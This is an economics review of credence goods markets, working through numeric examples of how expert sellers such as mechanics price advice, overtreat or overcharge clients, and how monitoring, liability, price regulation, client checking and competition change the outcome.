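Suppose half the clients in the running example are drivers, who lose 4 more from either problem, so that their losses are 14 and 34. The prior is still 0.2 for everyone. A seller with separate lists could charge ordinary clients 10 and 18 as before, earning 6 from each, and charge drivers 14 and 22, earning 10 from each. His average profit would be 8. If he has to post one list, he can earn at most 6 per client. He can charge 10 and 18 and earn 6 from every client, or charge 14 and 22 and lose the ordinary clients, which lowers his average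 to 5.

Here the seller's advice didn't create the difference between drivers and ordinary clients, so he doesn't have to be willing to treat a driver as an ordinary client, or an ordinary client as a driver. Separate pricing makes the drivers worse off. On the common price list, each driver gains at least 1.20 on average, because she could ignore the advice and pay 10 for a minor treatment that is worth 11.20 to her. With a separate list, she may gain nothing.

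### Charging everyone the same and cheating some of them

Yuk-fai Fong's *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?* (2005) considers a seller who can see which customers would pay more but cannot charge them more. According to Hyndman and Ozerturk's *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (2008), Fong showed that experts may choose whom to cheat based on customers' characteristics, and that they target those who value the repair highly or are expensive to serve. Selective cheating can then take the place of price discrimination.

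Hyndman and Ozerturk build on Fong's model. Unlike Hu and Lei's, it assumes liability instead of verifiability, and the client can only accept or refuse what the expert recommends. Fraud can therefore only take the form of overcharging.

In an example of this cheating, one client in ten has a serious problem. Curing a minor problem costs the expert 4 and is worth 10 to every client. Curing a serious one costs him 12 and is worth 28 to half of the clients and 20 to the other half. He knows which half each client is in but has to charge them all the same prices. His best prices are 10 for curing a minor problem and 20 for curing a serious one.

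The expert earns 6 on a minor problem if he is honest. If he bills it as serious and the client agrees, he earns 20 − 4 = 16. Clients who are told the problem is serious therefore have to refuse five times out of eight, which lowers the average profit from lying to 6. A client who values a serious repair at 20 always refuses if she suspects any cheating, because the repair is then worth less than 20 to her, so the expert is honest with her.

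The expert can't be honest with clients who value the repair of a serious problem at 28, because if they trusted him they would always accept, and he would then start lying. Of every 100 such clients, 90 have a minor problem and 10 have a serious one. In equilibrium he overcharges 8 of the 90, so 18 clients hear "serious". The repair is worth only 10 to a client with a minor problem, so its average value to these 18 is (10 × 28 + 8 × 10) ÷ 18 = 20, which makes them just as hesitant as the other clients.

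If the expert could charge the two groups 28 and 20, he would be honest with both and stop overcharging, and his profit would rise slightly, from 5.70 to 5.75 per client. The high-value clients would still gain nothing, and they would accept a serious repair only a quarter of the time instead of three-eighths, so more of their serious problems would go untreated. A ban on price discrimination doesn't protect them in this example, because the expert uses false bills to take what he isn't allowed to charge openly, and some of it is wasted in the process.

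### Does it help to be well informed?

Hyndman and Ozerturk find in a theoretical model that the clients most often cheated are well-informed ones who know that they would benefit a lot from a serious repair. They were testing the advice, often given in consumer columns, to read up on your car before you visit a garage.

In the same example, if half of the clients don't know whether a serious repair would be worth 28 or 20 to them, those clients expect it to be worth 24. Among clients with a minor problem, at a price of 20, the expert overcharges 4 of every 90 who are uninformed, 8 of every 90 informed clients who value the serious repair at 28, and none of the informed clients who value it at 20. If only one client in five is informed, his best price for the serious repair rises to 24. Uninformed clients expect the repair to be worth exactly that much, so he has to be honest with them and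 cheats only the informed clients who value it at 28.

Information can also make the whole market less efficient. When no clients are informed, the expert charges 24 and is honest, and 7 clients in 100 refuse a repair they need. When half the clients are informed, he charges 20 and cheats, and refusals rise to 8.75 in 100, including some by clients whose minor problem he has described as serious. Hyndman and Ozerturk prove that whenever some clients know their own benefit, required treatments go undone more often than when none do.

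The kind of information matters, though. In another version of the model, all clients get the same benefit from a serious repair, but some arrive with a rough idea of whether their problem is serious. The expert is honest with everybody, including clients who expect the worst, because he charges the full value of a serious repair. At that price, even they would refuse if they thought he might be lying. The result depends on his charging exactly that price, so it may well fail in a real garage. Still, the two versions suggest that a customer who reads about her symptoms is in a different position from one who lets the mechanic know how badly she needs the car.

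### Selling different amounts of advice

Often the seller can't tell which kind of client he is facing. He can still use second-degree price discrimination, offering several packages and letting clients choose among them, as airlines do with flexible and restricted tickets. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, find that in credence goods markets the packages differ in how much advice they include. Some clients get too much treatment if clients differ mainly in the expected cost of treating them properly, and some get too little if they differ mainly in the surplus from having their needs met.

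A garage that offers two packages can illustrate both distortions. Repairing a minor problem costs the garage 4 and a serious one 12, and each customer must commit to a package before the diagnosis. For 60% of customers, the chance of a serious problem is 0.2 and a working car is worth 20. Proper treatment for such a customer costs the garage 5.60 on average.

The other 40% drive older cars, which have a 0.6 chance of a serious problem and cost 8.80 on average to treat properly. If the garage offered everyone an honest diagnosis and the right repair at the same margin, that margin could not exceed 11.20 without losing the owners of older cars. It can earn more with two packages. One includes a diagnosis and charges 18.40 for a minor repair and 26.40 for a major one, which averages 20 for a newer car and 23.20 for an older one. The other is a major repair for 20, with no diagnosis. Owners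 of older cars choose the second package, and the garage earns 0.6 × 14.40 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.84 per customer. But 40% of the older cars get a major repair they don't need.

The other distortion arises if everyone again has a 0.2 chance of a serious problem and a working car is worth 40 to the second group. The garage can offer a cheap package, which is a minor repair without diagnosis for 16, and a full service, which includes diagnosis and costs 24 on average. Customers with the lower value choose the cheap package. Those with the higher value are just willing to pay for the full service, since it costs 8 more and raises their chance of a working car from 0.8 to 1. The garage earns 14.56 per customer, compared with 14.40 if it offered everyone the full service at a price they would all accept. One in five customers who choose the cheap package still has a broken car after the repair.

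In both cases the garage makes the package without advice worse than it needs to be, so that customers who would pay more for a diagnosis don't choose it. If the garage could see which group each customer belonged to and price individually, it could give everyone the full service and earn more. This would also remove the waste, but the customers who value a working car at 40 would lose the gain of 16 they get from these packages.

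### Consumers who choose their own group

Some sellers can't control which price group a customer belongs to. The gaming platform Steam, for example, charges different prices in different regions, but users can get around this by disguising their location. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, study a market in which consumers choose their own segment before a monopolist sets a price for each segment. In the May 2026 version, they prove that the monopolist's profit then always equals what he would earn from a single price.

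To illustrate the argument, suppose there are 100 consumers and a product that costs nothing to make. Sixty consumers value it at 20 and the other 40 value it at 10. With one price, the monopolist charges 20, sells to 60 people and earns 1,200, since a price of 10 would earn only 1,000. If he could sort consumers himself, he would charge each group its full value and earn 1,600.

The consumers could instead sort themselves into two segments, one with all 40 low-value consumers and 40 of the high-value ones, and the other with the remaining 20. In the mixed segment, the monopolist earns 800 whether he charges 10 to all 80 people or 20 to half of them, so he is willing to charge 10. He charges 20 in the other segment and earns 400. His total is still 1,200, but the 40 high-value consumers in the mixed segment now save 10 each.

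The 20 people who pay 20 would prefer the lower price, but none of them can get it by joining the cheaper segment. If one did, the segment would contain 41 high-value consumers, and the monopolist would raise the price there to 20, because he would earn 820 at that price and only 810 by charging 10. If he strictly preferred the low price in the cheaper segment, high-value consumers would move in until he no longer did. A stable low price therefore requires him to be indifferent between the two prices, which means he earns no more in that segment than he would by charging 20.

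Other divisions are stable too, and the consumers' total gain can range from zero, as with a single price, to 400. No group of consumers ends up worse off than under a single price. Kuang and colleagues assume that moving between segments is free and that the price responds when even one person moves. If a single consumer were too small to affect the price, the seller would have to charge the single monopoly price in every segment. They justify their assumption with a model of finitely many consumers, in which the possible outcomes approach the same range as the population grows.

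Kuang and colleagues' result resembles Hu and Lei's theorem only to a limited extent. Their monopolist sells one product to people who already know what it is worth to them, and he gives no advice. Consumers' freedom to move between groups limits his profit, whereas a credence goods seller's profit is limited by his own temptation to mislead. A credence goods client also can't choose her own diagnosis. In the case with losses of 30 and 20, a client with a minor problem would want to join the group that pays 20, and a posted price list lets her do so. A seller who examines her first and then quotes her a private price can keep her out of that group.

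## Would monitoring the advice or regulating the prices help the client?

At a prior of 0.2, a seller who can say whatever he likes earns at most 6 per client, while one who must tell the truth earns 8.4. Most real sellers are somewhere in between, because an inspector or a professional body catches only some false advice. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, a working paper from October 2023, Hu and Lei find that having an authority check the advice more often never benefits the client as long as the seller sets his own prices.

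### A seller who is honest some of the time

The seller posts his prices and publicly announces a diagnostic test. He can design the test to identify every problem correctly or to label some minor problems as major. He then learns the client's problem and the test result. With a known probability, which Hu and Lei call his credibility, he has to report the result truthfully. Otherwise he can tell the client anything. Only the seller knows whether he has to report truthfully.

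Credibility can represent the chance that an inspector is watching, or the chance that a clinic withstands pressure from the companies whose drugs it prescribes. Hu and Lei took this set-up from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) and added prices.

Suppose credibility is 0.8 and the seller announces a test that always identifies the problem. Out of 100 clients, 20 have a serious problem and 80 a minor one. Inspectors watch the seller with 80 clients, and he correctly tells 16 of them "major" and 64 "minor". He is free to lie to the other 20, and he says "major" to all of them because it earns him more. So 36 clients hear "major", and 20 of them have a serious problem. A client who hears "major" therefore believes the probability of a serious problem is 20 ÷ 36, or about 0.56, and will pay up to 21.11 for the major treatment.

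The seller charges that, and 10 for the minor treatment. Every client buys what he recommends, and he earns 7.12 per client on average. Clients pay 14 on average, which is what they would have lost without treatment, so they gain nothing.

This only works if his credibility is high enough. As it falls, he lies to more clients, and "major" becomes less convincing. At a credibility of 0.625, he would say "major" to 30 clients with a minor problem as well as to the 20 with a serious one. Clients who heard "major" would then believe that their problem was serious with probability 0.4. They would pay 18, and he would earn a margin of 6 on the major treatment, no more than on the minor one. Below 0.625, he would earn less than 6 from these clients, so he could no longer gain by saying "major" whenever he was free to. His profit would be 6, the same as without any credibility, and the client's gain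 could again be anything from 0 to 2.4.

| Credibility | Price of the major treatment | Clients with a minor problem who hear "major", out of 80 | Seller's profit | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.625 | 18 or more | 0 to 30 | 6 | 0 to 2.40 |
| 0.7 | 19.09 | 24 | 6.48 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21.11 | 16 | 7.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 24.29 | 8 | 7.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 8.40 | 0 |

The threshold depends on how common serious problems are. It is about 0.83 at a prior of 0.1 and 0.36 at a prior of 0.3. At priors of 0.4 or higher, any credibility raises the seller's profit.

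### Why the seller keeps the benefit

Without monitoring, the seller can't profit from a price above 18, because clients would have to refuse often enough to cancel the gain. Monitoring forces him to tell some clients "minor", so "major" remains informative even if he says it whenever he can. Clients no longer need to refuse, and he can raise the price until the major treatment is worth no more to them than it costs.

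The threshold of 0.625 equals the share of sellers, five in eight, who had to be honest in the earlier example with honest and dishonest sellers. The clients kept the benefit of more reliable advice in that example because the price stayed at 18, but here the seller raises his price as his advice becomes more reliable.

Lipnowski and his co-authors found that a receiver can do better when the sender is less credible. In their example, a country's leader commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. If the bank is always independent, the leader chooses a report so vague that the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm will make a large investment only if the official report fully reveals the state of the economy, so the leader commissions one that does, and the firm's expected profit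 rises to 1/3. The mechanic also announces a fully revealing test once his credibility is above the threshold, but unlike the leader, he can charge for it.

Setting his own prices also protects the seller from sudden losses. If prices were fixed at 10 and 22, he would earn 7.33 per client at a credibility of 5/6 or more, but only 6 just below that. Lipnowski and his co-authors show that such sudden drops are common when a sender depends on being believed. If the seller can lower his price a little, his profit changes smoothly with his credibility instead.

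Monitoring reduces waste when serious problems are common. At a prior of 0.6, the seller would overtreat all 40 clients with a minor problem if nobody checked his advice. With a credibility of 0.5, he overtreats 20 of them, and his profit rises from 10 to 11.6 per client. The clients gain nothing in either case, but a regulator worried about unnecessary treatment might still want the inspections.

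At a prior of 0.2, more monitoring can leave clients worse off. If credibility is 0.625 and the seller happens to be honest at prices of 10 and 18, clients gain 2.4 each. If credibility rises to 0.63, he prefers to raise the major price slightly and lie whenever he isn't monitored. His profit rises by only 0.03, while clients lose their entire gain. Almost all of that loss is the cost of major treatments they don't need.

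### If clients know when the seller is monitored

Hu and Lei also find that the client gains nothing from knowing whether an inspector is present, at any credibility strictly between 0 and 1, even though the client could then ignore the seller's advice when he is free to lie.

At a prior of 0.2, the seller now posts prices of 10 and 30. When clients know he must be honest, they accept all his recommendations, and he earns 8.4 on average. When they know he is free to lie, he earns 6, as in the earlier equilibrium where clients refuse two out of three major treatments. At a credibility of 0.8, his average profit is 7.92, compared with 7.12 when clients can't tell whether he must be honest, because the lies he tells when unmonitored no longer make clients doubt his monitored advice.

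Clients may be worse off if they know about the inspections. At a credibility of 0.5, they could gain up to 2.4 from secret inspections, because the seller would not benefit from a major price above 18. If the inspections are public, he earns 7.2 with a price of 30, so he would not choose the price list that makes honest advice possible.

When the prior is above 0.4, the seller prefers that clients not know whether he is monitored. For example, with a prior of 0.6 and credibility of 0.8, he earns 12.56 if they can't tell and 11.76 if they can. Serious problems are so common that clients who can't tell will still pay a high price for "major", and he benefits from their trust even when he is lying.

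### Does the result need the seller's favourite equilibrium?

Hu and Lei again assume that the seller and his clients play the seller's preferred equilibrium. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that this is harder to justify when the sender's commitment is weak, since he may also be unable to steer others towards that equilibrium. But they prove that the assumption usually makes little difference near full credibility. With finitely many states and actions, the sender then gets almost his full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium, except for a few special cases of the receiver's preferences.

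Prices of 10 and 30 create one of these special cases because the client is never strictly better off buying either treatment. The seller can avoid this by lowering both prices by a cent or two.

A credibility of 0.8 is further from 1, but the seller can still protect himself by announcing the fully revealing test and charging just under 10 for the minor treatment and just under 20 for the major one. Clients might expect the most perverse advice possible from an unmonitored seller, with "major" for all 16 of the minor problems and for none of the 4 serious ones. Even then, half of those who heard "major" would have a serious problem, so the major treatment would be worth 20 to them and they would buy it. The seller is therefore sure of almost 6.72 per client, and the clients gain about 0.40. They gain exactly zero only in the seller's favourite equilibrium, but he can keep most of the benefit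 without it.

### A price cut that hurts the client

A regulator could set the prices to stop the seller from raising them, but lowering a price can leave the client worse off. Suppose she sets prices of 10 for a minor repair and 18 for a major one, and the seller advises honestly. Clients then gain 2.4 each on average. If she lowers the minor price to 9 and leaves the major price at 18, the client's best possible gain falls to 0.5.

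The expert's margins are now 5 on the minor treatment and 6 on the major one, so clients again have to refuse the major treatment some of the time. At a price of 18, they are indifferent between accepting and refusing it when they believe the chance of a serious problem is 0.4. Out of 100 clients, the expert therefore recommends the major treatment to the 20 with a serious problem and to 30 of those with a minor one. These 50 clients refuse one time in six and gain nothing. The other 50 are told their problem is minor and save 1 each.

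A smaller cut would do even more damage. At 9.99, the margins still don't match, and the client saves a cent half the time, so her best possible gain is half a cent. To restore her best possible gain to 2.4 by lowering only the minor price, the regulator would have to cut that price to 5.60. The client could then gain 2.4 by buying the minor treatment without listening to the seller.

If the regulator lowers both prices by 1, to 9 and 17, the margins stay equal, and honest advice is worth 3.4 to the client. Lowering only the major price, to 17, raises the client's best gain a little, to 2.6. The seller then earns more from saying "minor" than "major", but clients who are certain that their problem is minor are indifferent between paying 10 and refusing, so they can refuse one time in six without losing anything. These refusals are enough to keep the seller honest.

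Hu and Lei overlook this case when they state that any small move away from equal margins lowers the client's best payoff. Their formula gives no drop when the minor treatment is priced at its full value of 10 and the regulator lowers the major price. This exception is narrow, but 10 is the minor price that the seller would choose. If the minor price is 9, a small move in either direction lowers the client's best payoff.

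### What does the inspector check?

Hu and Lei also prove that when the regulator fixes the prices, the amount of monitoring does not affect the client's best payoff. At prices of 9 and 18, for example, that payoff is 0.5 at any level of credibility.

This is because the seller chooses the test. Suppose his credibility is 0.8 at these prices. Inspectors watch him with 64 of the 80 clients who have a minor problem, and he announces a test that labels 14 of these 64 problems as major. He also says "major" to all 20 clients with whom he is free to lie. In total, 50 clients hear "major" and 50 hear "minor", as they would without monitoring. He earns 5.5 per client instead of 5, because nobody refuses any more, and the clients still gain 0.5.

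The inspectors make sure that he reports the test result truthfully, but not that the test is accurate. If the regulator also required a test that always identified the problem, only 36 clients would hear "major". The treatment would be worth 21.11 to each of them and cost 18, and the others would again save 1 each. The average gain would be 1.76, more than three times as much as with inspections alone.

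At prices of 10 and 18, monitoring can't improve on the client's best payoff, because that payoff already assumes completely honest advice. It could still protect her if the seller were less honest. Without monitoring, he can overtreat so many clients that they gain nothing. With a credibility of 0.8 and a compulsory accurate test, he can mislead at most 16 of the 80 clients with a minor problem, and clients gain at least 1.12 on average. Hu and Lei's case against monitoring is therefore strong when the seller sets the prices, but much weaker when a regulator sets them and can also prescribe the test.

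Lower prices with equal margins still don't by themselves guarantee the client a gain. At prices of 9 for the minor treatment and 17 for the major one, her gain can be anywhere from 0 to 3.4. Without advice, the minor treatment is worth 8 to her and the major one 14, so she is sure to gain only if at least one of them is priced below that value. At 7 and 15, for example, she gains 5.4 if the seller is honest and at least 1 even if he isn't, because she can ignore him and buy the minor treatment.

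### When the diagnosis costs money

By this logic, the regulator should lower the prices to the seller's costs of 4 and 12. The margins would be equal at zero, and honest advice would give the clients the entire surplus of 8.4. But the seller would earn nothing, so he would stop making diagnoses if they took any time or effort.

Higher prices with equal margins would not solve this. If a diagnosis costs the seller 0.50 and clients can't see whether he has made one, he can save that money by guessing, since at prices of 10 and 18 he earns 6 from either recommendation. Clients would expect this and stop paying 18 on his word. In Hu and Lei's model, the seller advises honestly at equal margins only because diagnosis costs him nothing.

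Bardey, Gromb and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Sellers Who Provide Advice*, study how to regulate a seller who needs an incentive to find out what the buyer needs. He sells two products, each right for half of the buyers. He can pay for an imperfect check of the buyer's needs, but nobody else can see whether he has made it. In the 2019 working-paper version, a buyer who gets the wrong recommendation realizes before she pays that the product is useless to her, so the seller earns nothing from bad advice. Sellers of credence goods, such as mechanics, don't have this reason to give correct advice.

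If the check costs the seller 1 and is right 90% of the time, he is just willing to make it when a correct recommendation of either product earns him 2.50. He then expects 0.9 × 2.50 − 1 = 1.25, the same as if he always recommended one product and was right half the time. The two profits can differ, but if one product earns him 10, the other has to earn at least 3.33, or he will skip the check and recommend the first product to everyone. An unregulated monopolist may well set prices that fail this condition, and buyers then pay high prices and get no real advice.

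When the regulator knows the seller's costs, the best policy in this model is to set both prices at cost and pay the seller the same fixed reward for correctly recommending either product. In the example the reward is 2.50. The seller keeps 1.25 on average after paying for the check, because the regulator can withhold the reward for a wrong recommendation but can't fine him.

This policy is harder to apply if only the seller knows his costs. A seller who could supply one of the products cheaply would claim that it was expensive, then recommend it to everyone. To discourage this, the regulator pays larger rewards to sellers who report a low cost. It also lets sellers who report a high cost charge more than that cost, which reduces how much they sell. Buyers who need the product from a high-cost seller therefore pay more.

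Bardey and colleagues see a resemblance to French pharmacies. Since a ministerial order of November 2014, French pharmacists have been able to collect a fee, the same for every drug, for advising on prescriptions. The prices of most prescription drugs are capped, so pharmacists have little to gain from steering patients towards a particular one. In the model, though, the seller receives the reward only if his advice was correct, so someone has to check whether it was. The working paper notes that this takes a lot of information, even for products whose buyers can judge the advice afterwards. It would be harder still for a credence good, since a client whose car runs again after a major repair can't tell whether a minor one would have been enough.

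If buyers can recognize bad advice, they can do part of the regulator's job by sometimes leaving a seller who recommended the wrong product. The fear of losing future sales then replaces the reward and can make the seller check what each buyer needs. He still charges the monopoly price, because losing any one buyer is not enough to make him lower it.

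## How do liability, restricted choice, checking and competition change the result?

In the main model, the seller is a monopolist. His clients can verify which treatment they received and can buy anything on his list, but they can't check his advice. At a prior of 0.2, he earns 6 per client and the client gains between 0 and 2.4. Both figures depend on these conditions, some of which matter much more than others.

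### If the client can only accept or refuse

The accept-or-refuse rule that Fong and colleagues assume gives the expert a new power to keep a client from a treatment she would prefer.

On some price lists, the seller earns more if the client may only accept or refuse his recommendation. Suppose he posts 5 for the minor treatment and 14 for the major one. At a belief of 0.2, the minor treatment is worth 8 to the client and the major one 14. If she may choose freely, she buys the minor treatment and gains 3, and the seller earns 1. If she may only accept or refuse, he recommends the major treatment to everyone and earns 2, while she gains nothing.

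Hu and Lei prove that the power to withhold treatments he doesn't recommend is worth nothing to a seller who has posted the best possible price list. In the client-worst equilibrium, no client wants any treatment except the one the seller recommends, so withholding the others changes nothing and he can still earn 6. But comparing the two posted-price games doesn't settle whether he could use the power to earn more.

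Hu and Lei show that restricted choice can't earn the seller more than 6, which is the most he can earn when he quotes prices after giving his advice. A seller who quotes prices this way can copy anything the expert does under restricted choice. For example, instead of recommending the major treatment at 18 and refusing to sell the minor one, he can quote 18 for the major treatment and a price too high for the client to accept for the minor one. The client faces the same decision either way.

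A client can still gain anything from 0 to 2.4, because clients already follow the seller's recommendation in the honest and overtreatment equilibria, and both equilibria remain. She can't gain more, because the seller takes 6 of a possible 8.4. The right to overrule the expert therefore doesn't help her when a monopolist sets his most profitable prices. It matters when somebody else sets the prices, or when he sets them badly, as with the list of 5 and 14.

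### If the seller must cure the problem but the client can't see how

If the seller is liable for a cure and the client can't verify which treatment he used, he has no reason to do unnecessary work, but he can overcharge her for the work he does.

In the running example, this removes all the waste, even though it looks worse for everybody except the seller. Suppose he charges 14 for any repair. The average loss is 14, so clients accept. They don't need to believe him, because he isn't telling them anything. The price covers the 12 that a serious repair costs him, so he turns nobody away. His costs average 5.6, so he earns an average of 8.4, which is the entire surplus.

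A flat price would fail without liability because the seller would give everyone the minor treatment, which is worth only 8 to a client who doesn't know her problem.

Fong and colleagues find that, for some costs and probabilities, the market is more efficient with liability than with verifiability, contrary to what economists had generally thought. The running example gives the same result when serious problems are fairly common.

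| Prior | Surplus available | Profit with verifiability | Client's gain with verifiability | Profit with liability | Client's gain with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.60 | 6 | 0 to 0.60 | 5.91 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8.40 | 6 | 0 to 2.40 | 8.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 13.20 | 10 | 0 | 13.20 | 0 |

The client gains nothing from liability in any of these rows, and at a prior of 0.2 she loses the chance of gaining 2.4 from an honest seller. Liability stops the seller from wasting surplus on treatments that clients don't need, but a monopolist can keep all the surplus this saves.

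### Lies and refusals when serious problems are rare

The flat price no longer works when the prior is below 0.1. At 0.05, the average loss is 11, which is less than the 12 that a serious repair costs the seller. A seller who charged 11 for everything would turn away the serious cases. Clients would realize that anyone he agreed to treat had a minor problem, and they wouldn't pay more than 10.

The seller then has to charge more for serious problems, which tempts him to lie. In *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*, Liu and Ma (2022) say the main lesson of the older two-problem models is that clients can discipline him by sometimes refusing. The earliest model they cite for this is in *Honesty in a Model of Strategic Information Transmission* (Pitchik and Schotter, 1987).

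When prices are fixed, clients' refusals limit the seller's lies but don't stop them. Suppose he charges 10 for a minor repair and 20 for a major one, and 5 of his 100 clients have a serious problem. It wouldn't make sense for clients to refuse every major repair. If they did, the seller would have no reason to lie, and clients with a serious problem would be turning down a repair worth 30 to them at a price of 20.

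As in the earlier example based on Fong's model, clients accept a major repair three times in eight, so the seller earns no more by lying than by telling the truth. He lies to 5 of the 95 clients with a minor problem. Those 5 and the 5 with a serious problem all hear "major", so the repair is worth exactly 20 to them on average. Clients sometimes refuse the repair because he may be lying, and the risk of refusal keeps him from lying more often.

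| Price of a major repair | Minor problems billed as major, out of 95 | Clients who accept after hearing "major" | Serious problems cured, out of 5 | Seller's profit per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 55% | 2.7 | 5.78 |
| 20 | 5 | 37.5% | 1.9 | 5.85 |
| 30 | 0 | 23% | 1.2 | 5.91 |

A lower price for the major repair leads to more lying, because clients will accept a cheaper repair on weaker evidence. It also means that more of the serious problems get cured. Clients gain nothing at any of these prices, since those who hear "minor" pay the full value of the repair and those who hear "major" are indifferent between accepting the repair and refusing it.

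A seller who can choose the price will choose 30. At that price the client refuses unless she is certain that he is telling the truth, so he never lies. Even so, more than three-quarters of the serious problems go uncured.

### When losses come in every size

Real garages see more than two kinds of fault, so Liu and Ma let the loss take any value in a range and assume that larger losses cost more to repair. The seller posts no prices. He examines the client, learns her exact loss, and then either quotes a price for the repair or turns her away. Liu and Ma prove that in every equilibrium, some losses worth repairing go unrepaired.

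In one of their examples, with the amounts multiplied by 100, losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 300. The cost of repair is the square of the loss divided by 200, so a loss of 100 costs 50 to repair, a loss of 150 costs 112.50 and a loss of 200 costs 200. Repairs are worthwhile for losses below 200.

For all of those repairs to happen, clients would have to accept every quote. The seller would then quote everyone the same price, the highest that clients accept. That price couldn't be higher than 150, the average of the losses from 100 to 200. But repairing a loss above about 173 costs the seller more than 150, so he turns those clients away.

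Clients who get a quote now know that their loss is below 173, and they will pay only 136.60, the new average. At that price, the seller turns away anyone with a loss above 165, which lowers the average again. The process stops at a loss of about 162 and a price of about 131, where the average loss of the clients he accepts equals his cost of serving the client with the largest loss. Clients with losses between 162 and 200 get no repair, although each would have paid more than the repair costs if she had known what was wrong.

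Liu and Ma compare this to George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which sellers withdraw good used cars because buyers will pay only what an average one is worth. Here, clients pay according to the average loss, but the seller decides whom to treat according to the cost of each case.

There is also an honest equilibrium, in which the seller charges each client exactly what she would lose. Clients refuse more often as the quote rises, which stops him from exaggerating. They always accept a quote of 100, accept a quote of 150 one time in three, and never accept 200. Car owners are unlikely to calibrate their refusals this finely, and Liu and Ma find the single price more plausible. They add that a single price would produce the mixed reviews that many experts get. If clients later learned their losses, one with a loss of 100 would find that she had overpaid by 31, and one with a loss of 160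 would find that she had got a bargain.

In both equilibria the average client gains nothing. The seller earns 13.48 per client with the single price, out of a possible 16.67, and 8.33 with honesty. This reverses a finding from two-problem models with liability, in which honesty was the most profitable policy whenever the average loss was less than the cost of a major repair.

The seller could do even better if he knew less about each client's loss. Suppose everyone knows that his test shows only whether a loss is above or below 200. He charges 150 to every client whose loss is below 200, and he can't tell when he quotes the price which of them will be expensive to treat. His costs for this group average 116.67, so he is willing to treat them all, and he takes the entire surplus. This works only if he honours the quote even after he opens the engine and finds an expensive fault.

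The claim that some losses always go unrepaired depends on borderline cases, in which the repair costs almost as much as it saves. Those repairs always cost more than the average loss. In the running example at a prior of 0.2, even the serious repair costs less than the average loss, so one price works for everyone. Borderline cases seem realistic for cars and household appliances, which people do sometimes scrap when they aren't quite worth fixing.

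### If the client can pay to check the advice

So far the client could protect herself only by refusing the seller's recommendation. Kim also lets her pay to test it and choose the test's accuracy. The seller posts his prices first, and he is again liable but can hide which treatment he used. Kim assumes that the average loss is below the cost of a major repair, which rules out a flat price.

In Kim's numerical example, a minor problem costs the client 3 if left unrepaired, and a serious one costs 5. The seller spends 1 to repair a minor problem and 4 to repair a serious one. One client in four has a serious problem, so repairing every problem yields an average surplus of 1.75 per client.

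If checking is prohibitively expensive, the outcome is the honest one described above. The seller charges 3 and 5 and earns 1.625, while clients refuse half of the major repairs and gain nothing.

If checking is free, the client will catch any lie, so the seller is honest. Clients accept everything, and he earns the full 1.75 at the same prices of 3 and 5. The client can't bargain by threatening to refuse a price of 5, because the threat isn't credible. If the seller lowered the price by a cent, she would check the diagnosis, find it correct and buy, since she would gain a cent.

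When checking has a moderate cost, the client would never check at a price of 5, because even if the test confirmed a serious problem, she would gain nothing from the repair and would still have paid for the test. The seller therefore has to charge less than 5 to get her to check. He wants her to check because a client who does can accept most true recommendations and refuse most false ones, whereas a client who refuses at random turns down both equally often. In Kim's example, when one unit of information costs 0.1, the seller's best price for the major repair is about 4.8.

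The seller also has to lie occasionally. If he never lied, clients would have no reason to pay for a test. They would accept his advice untested, and he would then start lying to everyone. Fraud therefore persists in this model, unlike in the simpler model with refusals alone, even though all clients are alike and the seller sets his own prices.

The seller has to offer a discount that more than covers the cost of the test, because the client chooses the test. Suppose a test would bring her benefits worth 0.10 and cost 0.10. A test half as informative would bring her 0.05 but cost less than 0.05, because in Kim's model each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. She would buy the weaker test and come out ahead. So whenever she chooses to check, she gains something. This result assumes that she can adjust the test freely. A client who could only buy a standard second opinion at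 a fixed fee might not gain anything.

The gain is small in Kim's example, peaking at roughly 0.05 per client, about 3% of the surplus, while the seller's profit rises steadily as checking gets cheaper. Kim expects AI diagnostic tools to help clients by making checks cheap but not free, and warns that clients would lose this gain if checks became free. That warning assumes a monopolist. A client who could check for free and also take her car elsewhere would be in a much stronger position.

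### If the client can go elsewhere

Suppose two sellers in the running example posted price lists that clients could compare for free. As long as clients expected honest advice at equal margins, each seller would undercut the other until prices fell to the costs of 4 and 12. The client would gain the whole 8.4 and the sellers would make no profit.

But a client often learns the price only after an expert has examined her, and another examination costs her time and money. Liu and Ma show that both of their monopoly equilibria survive in such a market, however many experts it has. If every expert would quote her the same price, she gains nothing by visiting another, so each expert can behave like a monopolist. This resembles the economist Peter Diamond's 1971 paradox, in which even a tiny search cost lets competing shops charge the monopoly price. Liu and Ma claim only that these equilibria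 exist, and there may be others in which experts charge different prices and clients do search.

Second opinions can also show whether an expert has done the work of diagnosis. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky study experts who must make an effort to find the fault. According to Liu and Ma's summary, there is a continuous range of possible faults, so two experts who were guessing would practically never name the same one. If their diagnoses agree, the client knows that both made the effort, and she can hire either. The method does not stop experts from exaggerating when they know what is wrong and share the same reason to overstate it, which is the problem in the rest of this literature.

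Competition has more effect if some clients always shop around. In *Search and Competition in Expert Markets*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that some clients, the "shoppers", can visit every expert for free, while the rest pay for each visit after the first. Experts must cure the problem and clients can verify the treatment, so an expert who lies about the problem overtreats the client. Experts vary their prices unpredictably, because a rival could undercut any fixed price above cost and win all the shoppers.

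If visits are cheap enough, the only equilibrium is honest. Suppose there are two experts with the costs of the running example, half the clients are shoppers, and an extra visit costs the others 1. No expert can charge more than 2.22 above cost for either treatment, because at any higher markup a client who has to pay for visits would rather try the other expert. The limit is the same for both treatments because a visit costs her the same whatever is wrong with her car. At a prior of 0.2, the experts together earn about 1.11 per client, and the average client gains about 7.29.

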